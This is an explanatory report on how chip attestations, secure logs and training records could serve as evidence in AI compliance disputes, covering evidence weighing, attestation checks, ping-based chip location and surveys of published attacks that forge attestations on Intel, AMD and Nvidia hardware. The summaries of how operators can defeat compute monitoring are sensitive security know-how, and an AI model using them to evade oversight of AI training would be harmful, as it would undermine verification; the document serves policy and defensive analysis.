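# Chip attestations, secure logs and training records as evidence in AI compliance disputes

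## The records, the parties and how evidence is weighed

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months in a data center. Governments that want to limit such training, or to know where the chips are, need a way to check what other governments and companies do with them. The machinery is one source of evidence. Many AI chips can produce a signed statement about their own identity and software. Engineers can build logs in which any later edit leaves a trace, and the files that a training team saves during training document how the model was made. The accused party produces all of these records on its own equipment, which makes them cheap and plentiful but also gives that party the chance to tamper with them.

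A dispute over such records might run as follows. Each of the 40,000 AI chips in a data center sends a signed status report to an inspector every day. On 3 March, 12,000 of them stop reporting, and they don't resume until 7 April. The company that runs the data center says that an update to the chips' firmware, the low-level software built into a device, broke the reporting function, and that the manufacturer took five weeks to supply a fix. The inspector suspects that the company switched reporting off to train a model in secret.

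Both accounts are consistent with the gap in the records, but the gap is long enough to make the suspicion reasonable. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 arithmetic operations per second, 12,000 chips perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in thirty-five days, which is enough to train a large model.

### Three parties and two rules

The operator is the company or state whose chips and training runs are under scrutiny, and the inspector is the body that checks compliance. Much of the technical literature calls them the "prover" and the "verifier". *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which the prover tries to show credibly that it is keeping an agreement, while the verifier draws its own conclusions from everything available. Under some agreements, each state has both roles.

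Two roles are enough only while the parties agree. In an agreement between rivals, the inspector may work for the accused state's main competitor and have its own reasons to see a violation, so someone else has to settle disputes. This adjudicator decides after hearing both sides, and may be a court, a regulator's tribunal or a panel named in the treaty.

This report uses two sample rules. The first bars operators from carrying out an undeclared training run above 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The second requires the chips to stay in a named country. Both resemble goals that Scher and Thiergart (2024) used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* to test what inspectors could check. Checking the second rule takes either people on site to count chips and install cameras, or chips that can show their location remotely. The first rule is harder to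 check because the operator has to show that no such run took place. Scher and Thiergart's approach is compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector confirms the entries, and the operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. In the dispute above, about ten million chip-hours are unexplained.

Even perfect accounting covers only the chips that the inspector knows about. An unregistered chip sends no reports, and nobody notices that they are missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the check on known data centers from the search for hidden ones.

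The inspector could also bring a simpler charge of a procedural violation. Baker and colleagues observe that a party that breaks the rules might refuse to cooperate with the checks, and that an agreement could make this refusal a violation. The adjudicator might then find that the operator broke its duty to report without finding that it trained anything in secret.

### The records in plain words

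Most of these records rely on the hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. With the widely used formula SHA-256, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Any change to the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An inspector who has the hash of the approved firmware can therefore tell whether a chip is running exactly that firmware.

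The holder of a secret key can use it to sign a message digitally, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a chip signs the message "chip 4471, firmware version 2.1" and someone later changes 2.1 to 2.2, the check fails. A successful check shows that someone signed exactly that message with the secret key, but not that the chip was the only holder of the key.

A commitment binds a party to data that it is not ready to show. For example, an operator gives an inspector the hash of a large file on 1 March and keeps the file. In June, when a question arises, the operator hands over the file and the inspector computes the hash again. A match proves that the operator already had this file on 1 March. The hash alone reveals almost nothing about a large file. If the file is short, such as a "yes" or "no", the inspector could hash both answers and see which matched, so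 the operator has to mix in a secret random number before hashing.

An attestation is a signed record of a machine's state. The chip hashes its firmware, adds its identity and settings, and signs the result with a key stored in the hardware. For example, an attestation might record that chip 4471 started up with firmware of a given hash and with debugging turned off.

The chip often makes such a statement on behalf of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Scher and Thiergart see a use for TEEs when one country wants to test another's AI model. The TEE would run only code that both sides have approved, and the test could produce a score without the model's owner seeing the questions or the tester getting a copy of the model. Researchers have broken several TEEs, so attestations from the affected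 hardware are weaker evidence.

A log is a running list of events. Engineers make a log tamper-evident by putting in each entry the hash of the entry before it. If the operator deletes the entry for 9 March, the entry for 10 March contains a hash that matches nothing in the list. The inspector needs a copy of the latest hash from time to time, because an operator who holds the only copy can edit an entry and recompute every later hash.

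Finally, a training record is the set of files that document how a model was trained: the code, the settings, the order of the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model saved at intervals. An inspector who has the checkpoints from steps 10,000 and 11,000 and the data used between them can recompute those thousand steps and check whether they produce the second checkpoint from the first.

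### How much a piece of evidence weighs

Suppose a finding turns up in 90% of violations and 1% of honest cases. Its likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90, so the finding is 90 times as likely if the operator broke the rule as if it kept it. The chance that the operator is guilty also depends on how common cheating is, so a ratio of 90 does not mean a 90% chance of guilt.

Suppose one in 100 of 10,000 operators cheats. The finding would turn up for 90 of the 100 cheats and for 99 of the 9,900 honest operators, or 1% of them. Of the 189 operators with the finding, 90 are guilty, so the chance of guilt is about 48%. In general, the odds of guilt after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 90, so odds of 1 to 99 become 90 to 99.

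| Chance of cheating before the evidence | After evidence with a ratio of 90 | After evidence with a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 25% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 75% |

A search that finds nothing is also evidence. In this example, 10% of cheats and 99% of honest operators show no such finding, a likelihood ratio of about 0.1, so the chance that an operator without the finding has cheated falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

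The starting probability is awkward in a hearing, because a state will not accept that it begins with a one in ten chance of having cheated. An expert witness can avoid this dispute by reporting only the likelihood ratio and leaving the starting probability to the adjudicator, as forensic scientists often do with DNA.

In the case of the silent chips, a secret trainer would very probably switch reporting off. Suppose 90% would. The strength of the evidence then depends on how often an honest data center loses thousands of reports for five weeks. If that happens to 1 in 100 honest operators over the period in question, the likelihood ratio is 90 and the inspector has a serious case. If bad updates do it to 30 in 100, the ratio is 3, and an operator whose probability of secret training began at 1% ends at about 3%. The gap in the records is the same either way, so the adjudicator needs a count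 of honest failures to know which ratio applies. The ratio counts only once for all 12,000 chips, because one faulty update or one order from management would silence them together.

An authentic record may still have no value as evidence. Suppose the operator answers the charge with 12,000 attestations, one from each chip, all dated 8 April, and the inspector finds that every signature is valid. The attestations show which firmware the chips were running on 8 April. But an operator that had spent March training a secret model could have reloaded the approved firmware on 7 April and obtained the same 12,000 attestations. Guilty and innocent operators would produce this evidence equally often, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change anyone's view of the charge.

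A better answer would be training records for declared work that account for the ten million chip-hours, with hashes that the inspector received during those weeks. A secret trainer would find these much harder to produce, because the chips cannot have done both jobs. Evidence can also carry great weight without cryptography. If an engineer testified that a manager ordered the reporting turned off, an adjudicator who believed the engineer would need little else.

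### Where governments stand in December 2026

Judging from what governments have announced, no agreement between states relies on chip attestations, secure logs or training records. A confidential arrangement could exist, but announcements by the United States and China, the two countries most proposals focus on, make one seem unlikely. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). When they met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary's description of the deal, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026),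 includes no means of checking compliance. A week later neither side had explained how the deal would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump also warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Machine records help least with the promise on military AI. Harack and colleagues, in their report for the University of Oxford, rated rules on AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable now and only somewhat more so after five years of serious effort. They were more hopeful about rules on data center computations, which include the first sample rule, rating them as not verifiable in 2025 but verifiable after the same five years. That rating rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that states will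 be able to spread a training run over many small data centers at little cost.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, reached a similar position in a different way. They proposed six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices that tap network traffic or measure things like power draw, and three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The layers that depend on people could start soonest, because an operator could probably get around the technical ones until they have had much more research and testing. Scher and Thiergart likewise judged that most of the approaches they surveyed were years from use, though they thought that physical access to data centers could often substitute for the missing technology.

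Engineers have since sketched a system that does not require a chip trusted by both sides. Devices on the data center's network cables would hash the passing traffic and send the inspector only the hashes, as commitments. The inspector could later pick some at random and require the operator to feed the underlying data into a secure on-site computer, which would report only whether the work complied. This design, too, does not help with data centers the inspector does not know about.

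Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. The newest proposal, by Chinese and Western researchers, dates from 24 November 2026. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing frontier AI, according to the newsletter article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

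National law has moved faster, at least on the second sample rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US export rule, in force since 19 November, that covers who may use advanced chips as well as where they may go. An exporter needs a license if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. That knowledge is a question for documents and witnesses.

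The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, comes closer to machine evidence, since it would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that helps to reveal illegal diversion. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, negotiators were still working on it in mid-November as part of the annual defense bill. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the text that a House committee passed in March. Under that text the Commerce Department may choose the mechanism, and either remote checks on the chip's location or periodic on-site audits would satisfy the law. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first.

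## Checking a chip attestation and stating what it proves

The inspector found valid signatures on all 12,000 attestations from the operator with the silent chips. The inspector still has to find out when each chip signed, whether each signing key belongs to a chip from the manufacturer, and whether the firmware listed in each attestation is acceptable.

The usual vocabulary for this check comes from RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2023 general design for remote attestation. The machine that makes the statement is the attester, and its raw signed statement is the evidence. A verifier checks the evidence against reference values, usually from the manufacturer, and gives its result to a relying party, which acts on it. The verifier may be a piece of software, possibly run by the company that sells the chip, whereas in papers on treaties "verifier" means the inspecting body.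 In a compliance dispute, the chip is the attester, and the inspector and the adjudicator are relying parties. The inspector can also act as the verifier, and should do so in a dispute.

### The check, step by step

Intel's (2026) documentation for its Trust Authority checking service describes the check for a server that combines Intel processors with Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip).

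The inspector starts by sending the server a new random number, which the chip must include in the data it signs. An operator can't reply with last month's report, because that report contains a different number. If the inspector sends the number at 9:00 and the reply arrives at 9:02, the chip signed during those two minutes. This works only if the inspector picks the number. In one mode that Intel describes, the software that requests the check generates it. An operator who ran that software could choose a number in February, collect the signed reports, and present them in April. The date on the 12,000 attestations is therefore weak evidence of when the chips signed them until someone establishes who chose the numbers.

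The server sends two signed reports, one from its CPU and one from its GPU. The inspector needs both because, as Intel explains, a GPU alone is not a complete trusted execution environment (TEE). The protected area on the CPU sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU and controls the data that passes between them. An inspector with only the GPU's report can't tell what software was giving the GPU its work.

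In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) trace the GPU's signing key back to a key that Nvidia burns into the chip during manufacture. Nvidia publishes few specifications, so they pieced much of their account together from patents, a presentation and their own experiments. Their sources conflict on which component inside the GPU produces the report. They conclude that this makes no difference to users, but an adjudicator should know that outsiders can't examine parts of the process that produces the signature.

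Anyone can create a key and sign a false report with it, so the inspector next needs proof that the key belongs to a real chip. That proof is a chain of certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular holder. Each certificate is signed with a key higher in the chain, up to a root key that the manufacturer controls. The inspector must get the root public key from the manufacturer, not the operator. Even then, a government that suspects the manufacturer of helping a rival state has little reason to accept the chain.

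If a chip's key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate, so the inspector checks with the manufacturer's online service whether each certificate has been revoked. Expiry may not remove a leaked key from use, because the chip's certificates in Intel's sample result don't expire until 31 December 9999.

The inspector then compares the hashes in the report with the reference values, which Nvidia publishes in signed files. The inspector also checks settings such as whether debugging is turned on, because debugging tools can let an engineer look inside the protected area. Intel's sample result shows debugging turned off.

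Old firmware can pass all of these tests. Suppose chip 4471 reports firmware version 2.1, which the manufacturer replaced in February after finding a flaw. The hash still matches the published value for 2.1, and the manufacturer's signature on the firmware is still genuine. Gu and colleagues similarly note that secure boot, which stops a chip from loading firmware without Nvidia's signature, can't guarantee that the signed firmware is free of flaws or that Nvidia hasn't withdrawn it. The last step is therefore to compare the version with a list of versions that were acceptable on the day of the check. The parties should agree on that list before any dispute so that they don't argue about it afterwards.

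These checks are quick for one server, but a large site requires many requests. Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so 12,000 chips need at least 1,500 requests. Each result has an overall pass or fail and a separate entry for each GPU. The inspector should keep the GPU entries, since an overall "fail" doesn't identify which chips failed.

### Why the raw report is better evidence than a pass token

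Intel's service can do most of this work and return a token, which is a signed file with the results. It forwards the GPU's report to a checking service that Nvidia runs and includes Nvidia's signed verdict in the token. This token may be all a hospital needs to determine whether a rented server is safe for patient data.

In a dispute, the other side will want to redo the check. Intel's sample token records the firmware comparison for each GPU as "success" but doesn't list the hashes that were compared. With only this token, an opposing expert could confirm that Nvidia's service issued the verdict but would have to trust that the verdict was correct. With the raw report, the certificates and the reference files, the expert could repeat every step on another computer, even two years later if someone had since discovered a serious flaw in version 2.1.

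The token is even weaker when the operator is a cloud company that runs its own checking service. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* is an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company whose blockchain depends on TEEs. It describes Microsoft's checking service as a proprietary black box whose customers trust Microsoft's signature instead of a hardware claim they could verify themselves. If Microsoft were the accused party, its token would amount to its own statement that it had passed the check.

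RFC 9334 calls it the "passport" model when the attester obtains a result from the verifier and presents it to others, and the "background-check" model when the attester hands its raw evidence to the relying party, who has it checked. If the parties to an agreement expect disputes, the agreement should require the background-check model.

Raw reports also keep people from mistaking a missing token for evidence of a problem with the chip. The token may be missing because Nvidia's service was down. When that happens, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token, and the random number may expire before anyone can retry. Intel also offers a checker that customers can run locally, but it still fetches the reference files and revocation status from Nvidia.

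A token records whether the manufacturer regarded the certificates as good on that day, which nobody can work out later from the raw report alone. The inspector should therefore keep both the token and the raw report.

### What a pass shows

| Shows | Does not show |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer certified the key that signed the report | That nobody has copied the key |
| The chip signed after the inspector sent the random number | What the chip was doing a month or an hour earlier |
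| The measured firmware matches an approved version | That the firmware has no undiscovered flaw |
| Debugging was off and the protected mode was on | Which model the chip was training, or whether it was training at all |
| The chips on the inspector's list replied | What other chips did, or how many others exist |
| The CPU's report and the GPU's report both passed | Where the server is, or who controls the building |

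The first row matters because researchers have extracted signing keys from some Intel processors and used them to forge reports that pass.

An attestation shows a chip's state only at the moment of the challenge, but an inspector can partly make up for this by sending challenges at random times. Suppose an operator needs unapproved firmware for a secret run and loads it for 2.4 hours a day, a tenth of the time. One random challenge a day would have a 90% chance of missing it. Over 35 days, the chance that every challenge misses it is 0.9^35, or about 2.5%.

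But a secret run may not need unapproved firmware. Nvidia's approved firmware works equally well for training forbidden and permitted models, so an operator who used it for a secret run would pass every challenge. For the rule on undeclared training runs, a pass therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however many chips pass.

An attestation can prove more if the parties plan for it. The CPU's report has room for a little extra data. A program approved by both sides could run in the protected area, hash the trained model and put the hash in the report, so that the signature covered the model too. The inspector would then know that this program had processed this model on this server, but would still have to account for the rest of the operator's chips.

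An attestation report showing that protected mode was off isn't necessarily suspicious. Gu and colleagues noted in 2025 that Nvidia had disabled the mode for groups of H100 GPUs working together. Large training runs need thousands of GPUs working together, so even an honest operator had to leave it off.

### Who controls the building

Google publishes the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines and signs the firmware's hashes, so a customer can confirm that a rented machine started with the firmware Google intended. The essay from Ritual points out that anyone with a suitable Intel machine could run the same firmware, even in a basement, and that the attestation would look exactly like one from a Google data center. The attestation identifies a genuine Intel processor and the right firmware, but it contains nothing from Google about where that processor is.

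An attestation that matches a well-known cloud's published firmware is equally consistent with a server in the operator's own building. In a compliance dispute, an operator therefore can't use the attestation alone to prove that its work ran in that cloud, with its guards and cameras. This matters for the rule on location, and also because the people who control the building can open the server and attack it physically.

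The essay separates three things that people tend to merge: protecting the code while it runs, measuring what is running, and endorsing custody, by which it means a verifiable statement about who physically controls the hardware and whether anyone can tamper with it. Processor makers supply the protection and the measurement. For custody, customers depend on the cloud companies, which differ:

- Microsoft's Azure provides a certificate chain that ends at a Microsoft root key, which does show that the machine is in Azure. However, the hardware report underneath covers a layer of Microsoft's own software, and outsiders can't match the running copy to the source code that Microsoft has published.
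- Amazon's Nitro system produces a single signed document that leads back to Amazon. It is the easiest to check, but it lacks the memory encryption of Intel's and AMD's systems, so it offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access.
- Google's ordinary protected machines had no such endorsement when the essay appeared. Google was reportedly working on one.

Intel is preparing a general solution. Under its Platform Ownership Endorsement, the company that runs a server would sign a statement about the processor's Platform Instance ID, an identifier already included in each of the processor's reports. Anyone who received a report could look for a matching endorsement. A factory reset would give the processor a new identifier, so the old endorsement would stop working. Any hosting company could sign such statements, not just the largest clouds. The scheme is voluntary, and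 Intel hadn't released the tools for it when the essay appeared.

An endorsement is only a signed claim by the company that makes it. It is useful evidence if that company is a cloud provider with no stake in the dispute. A signature from the accused operator adds little beyond making it easier to hold someone responsible for a false claim. An inspector who had visited the building and recorded the identifiers could sign a more convincing endorsement.

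### Where the chip is

A signal's travel time gives some evidence of a chip's location that doesn't depend on the operator's word. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If an inspector's server sends a random number and receives the chip's signed reply one millisecond later, the signal covered at most 200 kilometers of fiber there and back, so the chip is within about 100 kilometers. Over a radio link, where signals travel at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, the limit would be about 150 kilometers. The time the chip takes to sign loosens the limit. If signing takes five milliseconds, a test over fiber can't show that even a nearby chip is closer than about 500 kilometers, unless the inspector knows the signing time well enough to subtract it.

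A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light, unless someone has copied the chip's key to a nearby machine. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because an operator can delay replies, and busy networks and indirect routes slow down legitimate chips too. The inspector can send many challenges and keep the fastest reply, which removes the effect of temporary congestion but not that of a permanently indirect route. Suppose every smuggled chip replies slowly and one in five legitimate data centers has such a route. Persistent slowness then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of smuggling, which is enough to justify a visit but not a finding.

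This method gives a distance, but rules usually name a country. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. That is easily enough to tell Singapore from mainland China, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, just across a narrow strait. Similarly, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that delay-based checks are much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough for enforcing export controls. IAPS also judged that software alone could do the job at fairly low cost, and recommended a central register of chips alongside it.

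The 20-mile estimate comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. In September, CSET published *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which rated five ways to locate a chip: in-person inspection, mail inspection, video inspection, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and the timing method, known as ping-based location verification. To qualify, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspection and ping-based verification met all four criteria, as Feldgoise explained to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. All the others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

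CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two remaining methods. In-person inspections did not catch more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. This result comes from a model and concerns cost, so it doesn't show that ping-based checks would hold up against a determined smuggler. CSET warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and values them mainly for producing leads and raising smugglers' costs. It recommends ping-based checks, with visits to investigate what they find.

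CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and a trusted, government-certified third party to operate the servers that send the pings. Without that third party, a company with an interest in the result would be taking the measurements.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers could use it to monitor their chips across data centers, and its data could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Using the tool was voluntary, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To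 Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. A new head of compliance will report to the chief executive and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and infers their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). By comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The tool also lacks the independence that CSET wants, because Nvidia supplies it and sells the chips.

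The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from company policy into law. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Senate version would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the act and two other export measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing protested (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the plan on 3 December, and he was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026). As of 5 December the act is not yet law, but its chances are good because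 Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

Chip companies have opposed it mainly by arguing that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's own representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", but put nothing in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when reporters asked about this. Independent experts who spoke to Reuters agreed with Foster that the technology is readily available and that much of it is already in Nvidia's chips.

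Trade associations also argued that the technology needs validation at global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, replied that this is circular, because nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it, and added that working prototypes already run on H100 chips. Nvidia has since required overseas customers to use its own tool, which weakens the claim that location tracking is infeasible but doesn't show how well such a tool works when the customer is trying to defeat it.

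The argument over feasibility matters legally because the House committee text that Rehman quotes gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment. A company that wanted a weaker requirement could argue that ping-based checks weren't feasible on that date. The text applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it doesn't seem to cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

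The act may also produce records of very uneven value. Besides remote checks and on-site audits, the draft would accept company attestations, according to Newsroom America. These are a firm's own assurances about its chips, not signatures from the hardware. Faisal mentions inventory monitoring as another option, but CSET found that inventory tools aren't secure enough. An adjudicator who hears that a chip complied with the act would have to ask which method the exporter used.

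Another objection is that even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects location data to identify a chip's user, but it doesn't affect the second sample rule, which concerns only the country the chip is in.

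## Broken trusted execution environments and what they do to the weight of an attestation

A valid signature shows that someone used a key the manufacturer certified. That helps the operator in a dispute only if the operator couldn't have made a certified key sign something false. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly shown that the owner of a server can do this, sometimes with equipment that costs less than a laptop.

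Most of the breaks concern three products. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Intel's older SGX protects a single program. All three are designed to keep out even the hypervisor, the software a server's owner uses to run the virtual machines. Nvidia's protection for GPUs relies on a protected virtual machine on the CPU, so a break there can also undo the GPU's protection.

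An attacker who steals a signing key can forge attestation reports on any computer, while one who tricks a genuine chip into signing a false measurement needs that chip for every forgery. A third kind of attack leaves the attestation true but worthless. In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) gained the ability to read and change the contents of an AMD virtual machine that had fully passed attestation.

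### Attacks that require opening the server

Earlier work put the cost of equipment for reading the traffic between a server's processor and its memory at around $170,000. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had read this traffic for under $1,000, using parts from second-hand marketplaces. They used the equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel machines with fully updated firmware, which Intel's checks rate at the highest trust level. With a stolen key they could sign any report. According to the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one of their forgeries had nonsense in place of the software measurements and still verified at the highest level. An inspector who compared the measurements with the reference values would have caught that forgery, but someone trying to deceive an inspector would fill in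 the approved values.

The team then passed Nvidia's attestation while running work on an unprotected GPU. They presented a GPU report from another computer as their own, along with the forged CPU report, so they didn't need to steal a key from a GPU.

This result weakens the most useful evidence an attestation could offer about training, a CPU signature covering the hash of the trained model. An operator with a stolen CPU key could sign the hash of any model without running the approved program. A count of GPUs is more reliable because each GPU signs with its own key, so even a report borrowed from another GPU has to come from a genuine one somewhere.

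An attacker can misuse a genuine attestation report without stealing a key. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection to prove which server is at the other end. None stopped an attacker from showing a genuine server's report while diverting the data to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). An inspector who checks a server's attestation before sending it sensitive test data could therefore be sending the data to a different machine.

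*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, describes an attack device that costs $159 in parts and takes minutes to install. After one visit, the attacker can do the rest in software. On Intel TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine, replaced its measurement with that of an approved one, and received a valid signed report from Intel's firmware. This worked even in TDX's stronger optional mode. DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, while earlier attacks had only read data, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). It also runs at the memory's full speed, whereas the TEE.fail equipment had to slow the memory down, which made that attack easier to notice.

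| Attack | Hardware | Cost and time | Result | Repair and maker's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10, brief access to a memory module | Attestations forged | AMD issued a firmware fix |
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000, under 45 minutes | Key stolen, attestations forged | No fix; Intel calls it out of scope |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50, one visit | Protected memory read and changed | No fix; both makers call it out of scope |
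| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with newer DDR5 memory; Nvidia's GPU protection by way of TDX | Under $1,000, about 15 minutes | Keys stolen, attestations forged | No fix; both makers call it out of scope |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts, one visit of minutes | Memory protection broken on all three, attestations forged on TDX | A physical attack, a type that both makers exclude |

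### Attacks by software alone

An operator can also forge attestations without touching the hardware. *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, April 2026) showed that someone who controls an AMD server's hypervisor and start-up firmware can interfere with SEV-SNP while it sets up its protections. They can then read and change the memory of a protected machine, turn on its debugging mode and forge its attestation reports. None of SEV-SNP's mechanisms detected this. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*.

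The researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) dates the fixes for its main server processors to November and December 2025, roughly four months before the public learned of the flaw. AMD rated the severity at 5.9 out of 10. That rating is a poor guide for an adjudicator because it reflects the attacker's need for administrative control of the server, which is a serious obstacle for an outside hacker but not for an operator, who already has that control.

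Further breaks followed within months. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BreakFAST*, forged attestations on two generations of AMD processors with a 100% success rate, needing control of only the hypervisor. *Mior* (2026), also from ETH Zurich, came in November. In one test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so that the malicious machine's signed reports described the harmless software. Mior also needs a device such as a graphics card, which an AI data center probably has. The flaw is separate from Fabricked, and the Fabricked fix does not stop it, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

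The table lists the software attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, including *RMPocalypse* (2025), which worked on every AMD processor generation that supported SEV-SNP at the time, and *SKYFALL*, which leaks data but doesn't forge reports. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) attacked the integrity of protected machines through simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core run two tasks at once.

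| Attack | Control needed | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (October 2025) | Hypervisor | All of SEV-SNP's guarantees broken | AMD issued firmware fixes |
| StackWarp (2026) | Hypervisor | Integrity of protected machines broken | Turning off simultaneous multithreading removes the opening |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Memory read and changed, attestations forged | Firmware from November and December 2025 |
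| BreakFAST (May 2026) | Hypervisor | Debugging turned on, attestations forged | AMD accepts it as in scope and supplies firmware fixes |
| Mior (November 2026) | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and a device such as a graphics card | Memory read and changed, attestations forged | Security firmware dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Hypervisor | Secrets read, including a disk-encryption key | Microcode dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for November |

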